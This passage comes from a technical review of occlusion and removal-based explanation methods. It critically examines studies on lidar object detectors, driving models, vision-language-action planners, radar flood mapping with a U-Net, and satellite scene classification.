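The similarity is zero if the boxes have different classes or do not overlap. Otherwise it is the product of the new box's confidence, its closeness in position, its agreement in size and its agreement in heading. Closeness in position is 1 minus the distance between the centres in metres, with a minimum of zero. If the confidence is 0.8, the centres are 0.2 metres apart, and agreement in size and heading is 0.9 each, the similarity is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.52.

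Suppose four runs give similarities of 0.7, 0.6, 0.1 and 0. A point on the licence plate that was present in the first two runs gets 0.65, and a point on the door that was present in the first and third gets 0.40. As with RISE, these values are meaningful only relative to those of other points.

### What three lidar detectors respond to

Schinagl and colleagues aligned and averaged the maps of many cars from KITTI, a standard driving dataset. They compared PointPillars with two other detectors, SECOND and PV-RCNN. The A-pillars in the table are the narrow posts on either side of the windscreen.

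| Detector | Unit of processing | Licence plates | A-pillars |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | Vertical columns | Strong focus | Little importance |
| SECOND | Voxels | Less important | More important than for PointPillars |
| PV-RCNN | Voxels and individual points | Balanced with other parts | Used most effectively |

All three detectors relied on a car's roof but little on its doors. For pedestrians, they relied most on the outline of the head and shoulders. When PointPillars mistook a trailer for a car, the map highlighted the trailer's licence plate.

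Schinagl and colleagues attribute the A-pillar differences to the coarseness of the columns, which may blur narrow structures. This is plausible, but the detectors also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. Their explanation for the licence plates, that plates reflect laser light strongly, has more support. When they retrained PointPillars without reflectance values, its detections depended more on the edges of the car.

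To check the attribution maps, the researchers removed points from inside the detected boxes in order of attribution. Removing the highest-ranked points first worsened detection faster than random removal did, and removing the lowest-ranked points first worsened it more slowly. But the scores stayed above zero even after every point in the boxes had been removed. PointPillars also detected objects in boxes that contained no points, and the maps linked these detections to distinctive gaps in the points on the ground nearby.

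A solid object blocks the laser and leaves a gap in the points behind it, so a detector can reasonably use gaps as a cue. Deleting points requires no fill value, but it can create a gap like the one a car would leave, so it may add evidence of a car as well as remove it.

### Would the model still stop?

An attribution map for an object detector can show why the detector found a pedestrian, but not whether the pedestrian would make the car brake. In *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, Li, Chan and Chen (2020) looked for the road user responsible for a decision by removing each one in turn. They used a Honda Research Institute dataset of 104 hours of ordinary driving, divided into 137 drives. Their network takes three video frames covering about a second and gives confidence scores for "Go" and "Stop", where "Stop" includes yielding and steering around a parked vehicle. It predicts what the human driver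 did and does not control a car.

The removal test has five steps:

1. Detect and track every vehicle and pedestrian in the frames.
2. Remove one of them from all the frames.
3. Run the network and record its confidence in "Go".
4. Put that road user back and repeat for each of the others.
5. Select the one whose removal gives the highest confidence in "Go".

The network fills the gap internally with partial convolutions, a technique other researchers had developed to repair damaged pictures. The filters skip the removed pixels and use the surrounding ones. The network also drops the features it had computed separately for the removed road user.

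Li and colleagues trained the network on images with such gaps. They removed a random road user from frames where the driver kept going and left the label as "Go", since the driver would presumably still have gone. They did not remove anyone from "Stop" frames, because they could not be sure what the driver would then have done. The network may therefore have learned to treat a gap as a sign of "Go". A constant bias would not affect the ranking, because every candidate leaves a gap, but large vehicles leave larger gaps, which might raise their rank.

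The table gives the percentage of test frames in which each method selected the road user that people had marked as the cause. The middle three columns average the results over ten thresholds for box overlap, from 0.5 to 0.95. The last column uses only the 0.5 threshold. "Attention test" is Li and colleagues' adaptation of Kim and Canny's causal filter, with detected objects in place of clusters.

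| Scenario | Test frames | Random choice | Attention test | Removal | Removal, overlap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing vehicle | 311 | 15.1 | 41.9 | 43.0 | 49.2 |
| Crossing pedestrian | 84 | 7.1 | 21.5 | 27.0 | 35.7 |
| Parked vehicle | 136 | 6.4 | 34.6 | 39.8 | 47.1 |
| Congestion | 99 | 5.5 | 62.7 | 81.0 | 92.9 |

The method works well when the car ahead has stopped in traffic. It is much less reliable for pedestrians, where only about 30 of 84 answers are correct even by the easier criterion. Its average lead of 7.5 percentage points over the attention test also comes largely from congestion. For crossing vehicles, the lead is only 1.1 points.

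These percentages do not measure faithfulness, because the labels identify what influenced the human driver and the network may have relied on something else. When the method selects the wrong car, either it has failed to find what the network relied on, and an engineer would fix the test, or the network did rely on that car, and an engineer would fix the network.

Removal can nevertheless show whether an object changes the decision, which a heatmap does not show. Suppose removing a pedestrian raises the confidence in "Go" from 0.1 to 0.4 in one frame and from 0.1 to 0.8 in another. The pedestrian could be the brightest region on both heatmaps, but the decision changes from "Stop" to "Go" only in the second frame. An engineer can compare that result directly with what a careful driver would do. Li and colleagues do not use this advantage fully in their accuracy figures, because step 5 selects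 a road user even when no removal changes the decision.

Redundant causes are still a problem. Li and colleagues note that a driver may stop for both the car ahead and a red light, so removing the car should not change the decision. In another scene, several pedestrians were crossing together, and removing any one of them gave a high confidence in "Go", although the others were still in the road. Li and colleagues suspected that the partial convolutions also weakened the features of the neighbouring pedestrians. When they instead painted realistic background over one pedestrian at a time and ran the same network, the confidence in "Go" was lower. This is only one scene, but it shows that how the gap is filled can change the apparent cause of a stop. *DROID* (2021) extended the work with a redesigned model of the driver.

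### Removing objects from current driving models

Recent driving models often combine vision and language. A vision-language-action model takes camera images, writes a short account of the scene or its reasons, and outputs a path for the car. Researchers can remove something from the input and measure how far the path moves in metres.

In *What Do They See?* (2026), Panda, Maia and colleagues tested Alpamayo 1, an NVIDIA model, on 210 street scenes from the nuScenes dataset. They used an image generator to replace one object at a time with plausible background, which gave 3,062 edited images. They then averaged several predicted paths for each edited image and compared the result with the same average for the original. Removing a bus moved the path by 0.66 metres on average, a traffic light by 0.48, a person by 0.46 and a car by 0.35. Among traffic lights whose colour software could identify,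 removing a red one moved the path by 0.76 metres and a green one by 0.23.

The results for individual objects were unstable, although these averages look sensible. Panda and colleagues ran the whole test three times with different random seeds. Only 39.7 per cent of the top three objects stayed in the top three, and 5.7 per cent of all objects kept their exact rank. An object's rank varied by 4.7 places on average. In a scene with 15 objects, about the average here, random ranks would vary by about 7.5 places. The rankings therefore contain some information, but not enough to explain a single decision from a single run.

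Removing an object brought the model's best path closer to the one the human driver took in 49.3 per cent of cases. Panda and colleagues take this as a sign that the model responds to the scene as a whole, but random changes would also produce a figure close to half. Running the model on the original image repeatedly with different seeds, or repainting an empty patch of road, would show how much the path moves when no object is removed.

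Panda and colleagues gave the model a single still image from the front camera and set the other camera inputs to zero, so even the unedited input was unlike normal driving. The most influential object in each scene was also usually much larger in the image than the others. Large objects may matter more because they are close, or the model may react more to large edits.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, removed objects inside the model instead of editing the image. They tested SparseDrive, a publicly available planner that represents each detected road user as a "query", a list of numbers that feeds into the planning stage. They set one query to zero at a time and reran only that stage. This avoids leaving a hole in the image, but the detection stage has already processed the whole image, so other queries may still contain information about the removed road user.

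Influence alone cannot separate a good reason for braking from a shortcut, since both change the path. Guo and colleagues therefore also rate how plausible it is that each road user could affect the car, based on its position, speed, class and detection confidence. At its simplest, their score is

suspicion = influence × (1 − plausibility).

A car directly ahead with an influence of 0.9 and a plausibility of 0.9 scores 0.09. A roadside object with the same influence and a plausibility of 0.05 scores about 0.86.

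The first test of the score used 400 synthetic scenes in which a simple planner braked for planted shortcuts such as mailboxes. Flagging objects by influence alone caught 92 per cent of the shortcuts, but only 34 per cent of the flagged objects were shortcuts. The full score caught 89 per cent, and 95 per cent of the objects it flagged were shortcuts. A test on SparseDrive covered 4,016 queries from 81 real frames. Plausible road users had 9.5 times as much influence on average as implausible ones, although in some frames an implausible one moved the path as far as a plausible one did.

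The result on synthetic scenes is encouraging, but those scenes and the plausibility rating both define relevance largely by position and movement. On real roads, a parked van beside the lane may hide a child, so a planner that slows down for it has not necessarily learned a shortcut. The score is therefore more useful on real frames for finding cases for a person to review than for proving that the planner is wrong.

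### Written reasons and planned paths

A vision-language-action model may write that it is slowing for a pedestrian when something else changed its path. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four such models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, altering the written text in some runs and the camera images in others. They either deleted the text or rewrote its driving decision, for instance from "nudge left" to "nudge right". They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning, so that a change of wording alone would not count. They also blanked the cameras to get a scale for comparison.

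The table gives the average change in the path, in metres.

| Model | Dataset | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.196 | 2.37 |
| ORION | DriveLM | 0.178 | −0.018 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA | PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.261 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.483 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.639 | 3.28 |

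Removing AutoVLA's text changed its path more than rewriting the decision in it. Rewriting ORION's decision had no more effect than a paraphrase, which is less surprising because its planner uses an internal summary rather than the written words. Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to the text's content, but rewriting its decision still moved the path only about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. Blanking every camera is an extreme change, and the models' response to it may be partly arbitrary, so this fraction doesn't measure the text's share of the decision.

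Manalu and colleagues also removed 425 objects cited as reasons in the text from three of the models, using software that erased the objects' shadows and reflections too. The new text no longer cited the removed object, but the new path did not always match the new text. They give examples of this mismatch but no rate. The change in the text is also fairly weak evidence that a model used the object to plan, because a model can describe what is visible without using it to plan.

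In unedited scenes where Alpamayo-1.5's text described a move left or right, its path ended on that side in 71 of 155 cases, compared with 187 of 202 for AutoVLA on DriveLM. Some of the apparent contradictions may come from bends in the road, since a car can nudge left within its lane and still end up further right. Even so, the median endpoints of Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" paths were only 0.01 metres apart, so the stated direction was almost useless for predicting the path.

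In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion without removing anything from the images. They asked 13 models questions about what would change if, say, a green light had been red, and compared the driving models' paths with reference paths for the altered scene. The best model answered 70.6 per cent of the questions correctly, and accuracy on the questions did not correlate with accuracy on the paths.

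Their benchmark also shows a limit of removal tests. It separates "active" objects, whose removal would change the car's behaviour, from "dormant" ones, such as a pedestrian waiting at the kerb who could step out. Removing the waiting pedestrian may correctly leave the car's path unchanged, so a low attribution does not show that the model would ignore the pedestrian if they stepped out. An investigator would have to move the pedestrian into the road to test that.

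### Maps as safety evidence

The 2022 standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a driving function works as designed but the design is inadequate, such as when a detector fails to detect pedestrians in dark clothing. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. Developers can combine their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use. The removal studies do not show that either document requires attribution maps or accepts them as proof of safety.

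Maps could still help engineers decide what to test. For example, after PointPillars misclassified a trailer as a car, engineers could photograph and scan trailers with and without licence plates and measure how often the detector fails. They would use the failure rate as the safety evidence and the map to explain their choice of test.

A collection of maps that show no problem is much weaker evidence, because serious failures may be rare. If an engineer checked 210 independent, randomly chosen scenes and found no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1.4 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. This calculation also assumes that the method would reveal every failure, which is doubtful when an object's rank changes from one run to the next.

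The documented uses are research experiments. Li worked on the Honda study as an intern at Honda's research institute, and the network only predicted what drivers had done. Guo and colleagues work at a research institute of the carmaker Geely, but they tested a public planner on public data. Manalu and colleagues and Panda and colleagues, working at universities, tested models that NVIDIA had released. None of these studies reports that a manufacturer used removal tests to approve a vehicle. NVIDIA showed VisualBackProp maps to people in its own test cars, but that does not make the maps part of a safety case.

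## Flood mapping from radar satellites

An investigator can delete lidar points without replacing them, but must fill occluded pixels in a radar image with some value. Any such value resembles the signal from some kind of ground, so the fill has a physical meaning that a grey square on a photograph mostly lacks.

Floods often come with cloud, which blocks ordinary cameras. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) works through cloud and at night because it transmits microwave pulses and measures what returns. *Beyond Backscatter* (2026) describes Sentinel-1, a European radar mission, as the main operational data source for large-scale flood mapping. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), Schlegel and Hänsch of the German Aerospace Center used Sentinel-1 images to test how much the choice of fill and patch changes one network's attribution maps. Most of the earlier flood studies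 they cite used such maps to check or compare models but did not test the maps themselves.

### Why calm water looks dark

The radar points down and to one side. Calm water acts like a mirror and reflects the pulses away from the satellite, so it appears dark. Soil and crops scatter the pulses in many directions, including back to the satellite, so they appear brighter. *StreamAZ* (2026) smooths the image to reduce noise, then uses this contrast to map water with a single brightness threshold.

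The rule has exceptions. Wind can roughen water until it looks bright, and steep slopes cast radar shadows that look as dark as water (Alaska Satellite Facility, *How do I interpret SAR images?*). In a flooded street, a pulse can bounce off the water and then off a wall, which sends a strong signal back. NASA (2024) calls this double-bounce scattering and notes that tree trunks cause it too. Flooding can therefore make a town or forest look brighter.

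Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, most land in an image lies near 0.6, calm water near 0.2 and the darkest pixel at 0. Filling a field with 0 to remove it then gives the network an image with a very dark pond in it. Filling a lake with a brighter value makes it look like land. Schlegel and Hänsch's network has only two classes, water and background, so it has to assign any fill to one of them.

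### The network and its training images

The network is a U-Net, a common design that gives every pixel its own class probabilities and takes the surrounding pixels into account. Schlegel and Hänsch randomly split about 450 images from eleven floods into 60 per cent for training, 20 for validation and 20 for testing. Each image is 512 pixels wide, and a pixel represents 10 metres, so an image covers about 5 by 5 kilometres. Each image has two channels, one for each recorded polarisation of the returning pulses.

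The images come from *Sen1Floods11*, a public dataset (Bonafilia, Tellman and colleagues, 2020). Analysts labelled the water by correcting an automatic classification of optical satellite images taken within two days of the radar images. Some labels may therefore be wrong because the water moved between the two images. The labels also include permanent rivers and lakes, so the U-Net detects all water, including water that isn't from a flood.

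Bonafilia and colleagues held out all the hand-labelled images from Bolivia to test models on a flood absent from the training data. Schlegel and Hänsch describe only a random split, so their test images probably come from the same floods as their training images, and the results may not carry over to a new flood.

### Relevance in a segmentation model

The U-Net gives a separate water probability for each of 262,144 pixels. Schlegel and Hänsch combine the changes in these probabilities into one relevance score per patch:

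1. Run the U-Net and select all the pixels that it labels as water. This is the attribution area.
2. Replace one patch with a fill and run the U-Net again.
3. At each pixel, subtract the new water probability from the original one.
4. Average the differences over the attribution area, leaving out any pixels inside the altered patch.

In symbols, the relevance of patch *i* is

*r*ᵢ = (1/*N*ᵢ) × the sum of [*y*(*x*) − *y*(*x*ᵢ)] over the predicted water pixels outside patch *i*,

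where *y* is the water probability at a pixel, *x* the original image, *x*ᵢ the altered image and *N*ᵢ the number of pixels in the sum. A positive score means that altering the patch made the rest of the water less certain. A negative score means that it made the rest more certain.

Step 4 leaves out the patch because the probabilities usually change most inside it. Suppose the U-Net labels 1,000 pixels as water and a patch covers 100 of them. Filling the patch lowers the water probability by 0.8 inside it and by 0.02 at the other 900 pixels. Averaging over all 1,000 pixels would give 0.098, mostly because the fill doesn't look like water. Leaving out the patch gives 0.02. A patch of background that lowers the probability by 0.02 at all 1,000 water pixels also gets 0.02, so the two scores are comparable.

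This choice also means that the map shows only how each patch affects the predicted water outside it. A lake's darkness may be the main reason the U-Net labels the lake as water, but the score leaves out any effect a patch has on the pixels it covers. If a patch covers all the predicted water, there are no pixels left to average and the score is undefined, which could happen in scenes with only a few small pools.

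Scores are also hard to compare between scenes because they are averaged over all predicted water pixels. If altering a patch lowers the water probability by 0.1 at 500 nearby pixels, the relevance is 0.05 in an image with 1,000 predicted water pixels but 0.00025 in one with 200,000. Schlegel and Hänsch found low scores in scenes with very extensive water and high scores in scenes with little water. The averaging alone could produce that pattern.

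### Patch size and shape

Schlegel and Hänsch used square patches of three sizes, with and without overlap, and superpixels of similar size. The table gives the number of runs each patch size needs on a 512-pixel image, calculated for strides of one patch width and half a patch width.

| Patch width | Width on the ground | Share of the image | Runs without overlap | Runs with half overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
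| 8 pixels | 80 m | 1/4,096 | 4,096 | 16,129 |
| 32 pixels | 320 m | 1/256 | 256 | 961 |
| 128 pixels | 1,280 m | 1/16 | 16 | 49 |

Larger patches produced larger scores because they altered more of the image. A 128-pixel square over a narrow river also covers a lot of land, so a superpixel that followed the river gave a different score for the same water.

Schlegel and Hänsch prefer small patches and superpixels because the resulting maps follow the structures in the image more closely, which makes them easier to read. They tested faithfulness only on maps made with 32-pixel squares, so they did not establish that the more detailed maps match the network better. Pihlgren and Främling's deletion results on photographs give some independent support for superpixels, but photographs and radar images are very different.

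### Five fills and three kinds of map

With the patch size fixed at 32 pixels, Schlegel and Hänsch compared five fills.

| Fill | Contents of the patch | Nearest equivalent on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Channel minimum | The lowest value in each channel | Very calm water or radar shadow |
| Class mean | The average of the background pixels | Uniform, average land |
| Stochastic constant | One value drawn from a distribution fitted to the surrounding pixels | Usually land, but water inside a large lake |
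| Patch substitution | A random patch from another image | Usually land from somewhere else |
| Pixel shuffling | The patch's own pixels in random order | The same ground without its structure |

They repeated the three random fills several times and averaged the maps.

Filling the patch with the channel minimum made nearly everything look important, the background more so than the water. Within one image, the score hardly depended on which piece of background the patch covered, so it was mainly a response to the fill. Schlegel and Hänsch similarly argue that the dark patch acts as an outlier against the brighter land. Someone who did not know the fill might conclude from such a map that the U-Net depends heavily on land all over the scene.

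Scores over water often fell towards zero with this dark fill. One likely reason is that a dark patch barely changes dark water. Constant fills have this weakness in general, since a region that already resembles the fill gets a low score even if it matters to the prediction.

With the class mean, the sign of the scores depended on the scene. In some scenes, covering water with average land lowered the water probability elsewhere, as expected. In others it raised the probability, so the water appeared on the map as a disturbance. Schlegel and Hänsch suggest that a large lake may contain bright, rough areas that count against the water class, and that covering them with a smooth patch removes this conflicting evidence. This explanation is plausible but untested. Covering only the rough areas in one run and only the smooth areas in another could test it.

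The stochastic constant and patch substitution gave maps much like those for the class mean, especially after averaging. Most pixels in the dataset are land, so most random draws are land too. All three fills therefore mostly test the effect of replacing the patch with land, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Pixel shuffling highlighted shorelines, where it mixes dark and bright pixels and destroys the edge. Inside a lake or a field, shuffling changes the texture but not the overall brightness. Narrow rivers also stood out, since a 320-metre patch can cover both banks. The results suggest that the U-Net relies on continuous boundaries as well as dark pixels. But a speckled mixture of land and water is also an unusual input, which may account for part of the response.

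### Sorting the scenes

Schlegel and Hänsch grouped the scenes into five clusters to describe when the sign reverses. They measured seven properties of each scene and plotted the scenes with t-SNE, which places similar items close together in two dimensions. They then identified the clusters on the plot.

| Cluster | Water in the scene | Effect of covering water with average land |
|---|---|---|
| I | Extremely high coverage | Raises the water probability elsewhere |
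| II | High coverage, mainly wide rivers | Lowers it |
| III | Moderate coverage, mainly narrow rivers | Raises it |
| IV | Low coverage, tiny branches and fragments | Raises it |
| V | Extremely low coverage, isolated spots | Lowers it |

The sign of the relevance changes three times as water coverage falls, so it does not follow coverage in any simple way. The clusters cannot explain the sign either, because the sign helped determine which cluster a scene joined. Of the seven properties used for clustering, only three describe the water in the image. The other four are the average and spread of the relevance scores over water and over background, taken from class-mean maps. Both signs do occur, but the table does not show that the type of landscape causes the difference. The researchers could test this by grouping the scenes by image properties alone and then comparing the maps.

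### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, named and studied the problem of conflicting explanations for the same prediction. They interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 had often encountered it. Most of these people considered two explanations to disagree if their top features were different, were ranked differently or had opposite signs. Nearly all of them thought the raw values from different methods were not comparable.

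Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, and sign agreement is the share that also have the same sign. If two maps have four of their top five regions in common, and three of those four have the same sign in both maps, feature agreement is 0.8 and sign agreement is 0.6.

In their results for photographs, agreement between methods depended on whether the methods scored superpixels or individual pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP scored superpixels and had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, scored individual pixels and had a rank correlation of 0.001. The superpixels were outlines of objects, so each photograph probably had only a few of them, which makes agreement easier.

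In a second study, 14 people said they encountered such conflicts in their daily work. Half resolved them by personal preference, for instance by picking a favourite method. A flood mapper who prefers whichever attribution map highlights the water would be choosing in much the same way.

Schlegel and Hänsch extend the disagreement problem to a single method with different settings. *GRANITE* (2026) includes such cases in its definition of disagreement, which covers explanations that differ because they mask features differently. But two maps can differ without either being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually the wrong question, because they rest on different assumptions about what it means for a feature to be absent.

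This argument applies well to the channel minimum and the class mean. Filling a patch with the channel minimum shows what happens if it becomes dark water, and filling it with the class mean shows what happens if it becomes average land. The two maps can differ and both be correct for the same network. Schlegel and Hänsch cite a study of climate models by Mamalakis and colleagues that recommends choosing the fill to suit the scientific question. The disagreement becomes a problem when someone publishes a map as "what the model relies on" without naming the fill.

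### The deletion results

Schlegel and Hänsch used a deletion test to find which maps matched the U-Net best. They deleted regions with positive relevance first, then zero, then negative. After each step they compared the predicted water with the labels using the Dice score, which is twice the overlap of two areas divided by the sum of the areas. The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.

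Maps made with the channel minimum did poorly. The area under the curve was typically above 0.7 in every cluster, because the score stayed near 0.8 for most of the test. The score began to fall sharply after about 60 per cent of the deletion in cluster I, 70 per cent in cluster II and 85 to 95 per cent in clusters III and IV. These maps rank background above water, so the score fell when the test reached the water.

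Results for the other fills varied with the scene:

| Cluster | Class-mean maps | Pixel-shuffling maps |
|---|---|---|
| I | Slow fall at first, area about 0.6 to 0.7 | Area near 0.7 |
| II | Dice about 0.3 within 30% of deletion | Area near 0.7 |
| III | Slow fall at first, area about 0.6 to 0.7 | Area near 0.3 |
| IV | Slow fall at first, area about 0.6 to 0.7 | Area near 0.3 |
| V | Similarly low within 10% of deletion | Area near 0.3 |

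The stochastic constant and patch substitution closely followed the class mean. Schlegel and Hänsch conclude that maps which rank water above background match the network better, but they do not call any fill the most faithful.

They treat the good results for pixel shuffling with caution. In scenes with small pools and narrow rivers, nearly all the water is close to an edge, so a map that responds to broken edges will highlight the water and do well in the test, even if the water itself did not produce the high scores.

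### What the deletion test rewards

For the deletion test, Schlegel and Hänsch first replaced deleted pixels with Gaussian noise, but the U-Net labelled the noisy regions as water regardless of what they had contained, and no longer detected real water reliably. They therefore made each deletion turn one class into the other, replacing water pixels with the average of the image's background and background pixels with the average of its water.

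This may favour maps made with a similar fill. The test replaces deleted water with almost the same fill as the class-mean maps use, but it replaces deleted background with something dark, which is closer to the channel minimum. The match is only partial, and it cannot explain why class-mean maps did well in clusters II and V but badly in the other three. Grading every map with several deletion fills would show how much the match matters.

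A larger bias arises because the Dice score covers only the pixels that the U-Net originally labelled as water. Deleting a water region changes those pixels directly, while deleting background can affect them only through the U-Net's use of context. The test therefore has a large built-in bias towards maps that rank water first.

The advantage is clear in the extreme case of a program that labels a pixel as water whenever it is dark and ignores its neighbours. Altering a patch never changes the labels outside it, so every relevance score is zero and the correct relevance map is blank. The deletion test would still score some rankings much better than others. If a fifth of the image is water and the program labels it perfectly, deleting the water first gives an area under the deletion curve of about 0.12, and deleting it last gives about 0.92.

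Such a program is a realistic alternative to a neural network. In Bonafilia and colleagues' tests, a brightness threshold scored 0.36 for detecting all water, compared with 0.31 for a network trained on the hand-labelled images. Both scores are the area shared by the predicted and labelled water divided by the total area they cover, as in D-RISE. The U-Net's nonzero relevance scores show that it uses context, but the deletion test cannot distinguish a map that describes this use from one that simply ranks water pixels highest.

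The description of the test is ambiguous, which affects this criticism. The formula includes deleted pixels, but the accompanying text uses the same symbol for an area that excludes them. The reported curves fit the formula better, because some end near 0.2. A score that excluded deleted pixels would return to 1 once there were no pixels left to compare.

The difference between clusters II and V probably has a similar cause. In cluster V, the score falls within the first 10 per cent of deletion because those scenes contain very little water to delete. The score takes longer to fall in scenes with wide rivers, so the earlier fall in cluster V does not indicate a more faithful map.

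In cluster V the score also rises again near the end. Schlegel and Hänsch attribute this to the removal of evidence against water. But by then the test has filled almost the whole scene with the average value of water, so the U-Net may label the small spots as water because of what now surrounds them.

A fairer test would grade only the water that has not yet been deleted, as the relevance formula does, and would compare each map with a ranking that simply puts predicted water first. If a map did no better than that ranking, the test would give no reason to compute the map. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, a comparison on tabular data, reports that users have no clear way to choose among many competing measures, so choosing another test may not settle the matter. Bluecher and colleagues' reliability score, which uses the model's confidence in the correct class after occlusion,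 could help compare the fills, but Schlegel and Hänsch did not set out to rank them by reliability.

### What 44 images allow

Schlegel and Hänsch set aside a fifth of their 450 images, or 90, for testing, but discarded those with a lot of cloud and kept 44. Cloud does not affect the radar, but it hides the ground in the optical images used to make the labels. The deletion results may therefore represent clear-sky scenes better than cloudy ones, where mappers most need radar.

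Five clusters of equal size would have about nine images each. If the areas for individual images had a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of nine would have a 95 per cent margin of error of about ±0.15. That would be small enough to distinguish 0.3 from 0.7, as for pixel shuffling, but not 0.6 from 0.7. Images from the same flood also tend to resemble each other, so 44 images from at most eleven floods contain less information than 44 images from separate floods would.

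The study used one network and one dataset, which is enough to establish that changing the fill can reverse a map, but not how often this happens with other flood-mapping models or which fill is best for radar.

### Reading one map in an emergency

Suppose an emergency mapper has a predicted water mask and a class-mean map that is strongly positive over a dark hillside. The mapper could conclude that replacing the hillside with average land makes the U-Net less certain about water elsewhere in the image, which is a good reason to check whether the hillside is in radar shadow and whether the mask labels it as water.

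The mapper could not conclude that the mask is wrong, or even that it would change. An average fall of 0.02 could mean that every water pixel drops from 0.90 to 0.88, which would not change the mask, or that 4 per cent of the pixels drop from 0.7 to 0.2, which would remove them from it. Counting the pixels that change class would distinguish the two cases.

A negative score over a lake means that replacing that patch with average land would increase the U-Net's confidence in the rest of the water. This is even easier to misread, as a sign of low confidence in the lake itself. With a different fill, the same patch might have a positive score.

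Turning a water mask into a flood map requires comparing it with permanent water. An attribution map cannot replace that comparison, whatever the U-Net relied on. *Large scale cross-regional remote sensing flood monitoring framework for operative mapping* (2026) subtracts permanent water recorded in OpenStreetMap and confirms a flood only if the remaining area exceeds a threshold.

Missed water is a more serious problem, because the usual attribution area contains only water that the U-Net detected. The Dice score in the deletion test also ignores missed water. If a flood covers 1,000 pixels and the U-Net correctly labels 600 with full certainty, an ordinary Dice score is 0.75, but the deletion test's version is 1. Missed water is a particular concern in towns. *UrbanSARFloods* (2024) points out that most large-scale deep learning work has concentrated on open areas, using datasets such as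 Sen1Floods11.

The relevance method lets the user choose any attribution area, so a mapper who suspects that a town has flooded could select its streets and test which patches change the water probability there. The test might show that nearby buildings keep the probability low, but the mapper would still need a ground report or another image to know whether the streets were under water.

An uncertainty estimate is a more direct guide than an attribution map to whether a flood mask can be trusted. *Quantifying and communicating uncertainty in SAR based flood mapping* describes a system that flags unfamiliar radar inputs and leaves them unclassified. In tests that included flooded built-up areas and vegetation, it separated unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones with a score of 0.921, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An established alternative, which compares the predictions of several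 networks, scored 0.603. An emergency team could use the flags to decide which areas to check first.

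## Scene classification in optical satellite and aerial images

A scene classifier labels a whole image tile with the kinds of land it contains, such as "arable land" or "forest", whereas the flood-mapping U-Net classifies each pixel. It outputs one score per class, so the occlusion formula applies unchanged. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) examined whether methods designed for photographs work well on such tiles. They cite a review of about 200 publications on explaining remote-sensing models. Only 16 of these publications measured the quality of their explanations, and the vast majority judged the maps by eye.

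### How tiles differ from photographs

Every pixel in a satellite or aerial image tile belongs to some class of land cover, so the tile has no background in the way that a photograph of a dog usually does. One class can fill the whole tile or occur in several separate places, and one part of a wheat field looks much like another. The evidence for a label is therefore often spread over a large area, with many parts that could each support the label alone.

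A tile can also have several correct labels, and some labels, such as ships and sea, often occur together. The map for one label may therefore highlight pixels that belong to another.

Many satellites record more bands than red, green and blue, so the fill for an occluded patch needs a value in every band. Zero rarely makes physical sense in all of them. For instance, some near-infrared radiation is always present over real ground.

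Klotz and colleagues used occlusion on three datasets, with a stride of 10 and a fill of zero. The occluding square was 50 pixels wide in all three, so the area of ground it covered differed greatly from one dataset to another.

| Dataset | Region | Bands | Classes | Labels per tile | Tile width | Square's width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigEarthNet v2.0 | Europe | 10 | 19 | 2.95 | 1,200 m | 500 m |
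| DeepGlobe | Thailand, Indonesia, India | 3 | 6 | 1.71 | 60 m | 25 m |
| Five Billion Pixels | China | 4 | 24 | 2.61 | 1,024 m | 200 m |

### A black patch on farmland

The network gave one DeepGlobe tile a score of 0.90 for "agricultural land". When Klotz and colleagues covered part of the farmland with a black rectangle, the score rose to 0.99. The occlusion formula therefore gives that patch an attribution of −0.09, as if the farmland were evidence against the "agricultural land" class.

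They attribute such results to the fill and size of the patch. The patch's size can explain why the score didn't fall, since plenty of farmland remained visible, but not why it rose. The network's response to black is a likely cause of the rise, but the rectangle might also have hidden something that counted against the label. Repeating the run with other fills would help to separate these explanations.

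When Klotz and colleagues covered most of the tile, the score fell to 0.38. This fall is unsurprising because most of the farmland was hidden, although they present it too as unpredictable behaviour. The rise to 0.99 is better evidence of such behaviour, but it comes from a single tile.

LIME has a related difficulty when any one visible superpixel is enough for a high score. Klotz and colleagues divided each tile into 15 superpixels. Suppose farmland fills a tile and the classifier needs to see only one of them. If LIME hides each superpixel with a probability of one half, it hides all 15 in only one of every 32,768 altered images on average. LIME will probably never record a low score, so its linear model will have no basis for weighting one superpixel above another.

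They add that LIME's similarity weights make heavily covered images count for less. This effect was probably small in their runs. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even a completely blacked-out DeepGlobe tile is at most 208 units from the original. With their kernel width of 500, the weighting formula given earlier gives that tile a weight of at least 0.84.

Methods that use a network's internals have other problems with these tiles. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, averaged over the whole image, so it can merge separate objects of the same class. Klotz and colleagues cite a scene in which Grad-CAM located only one of five aeroplanes.

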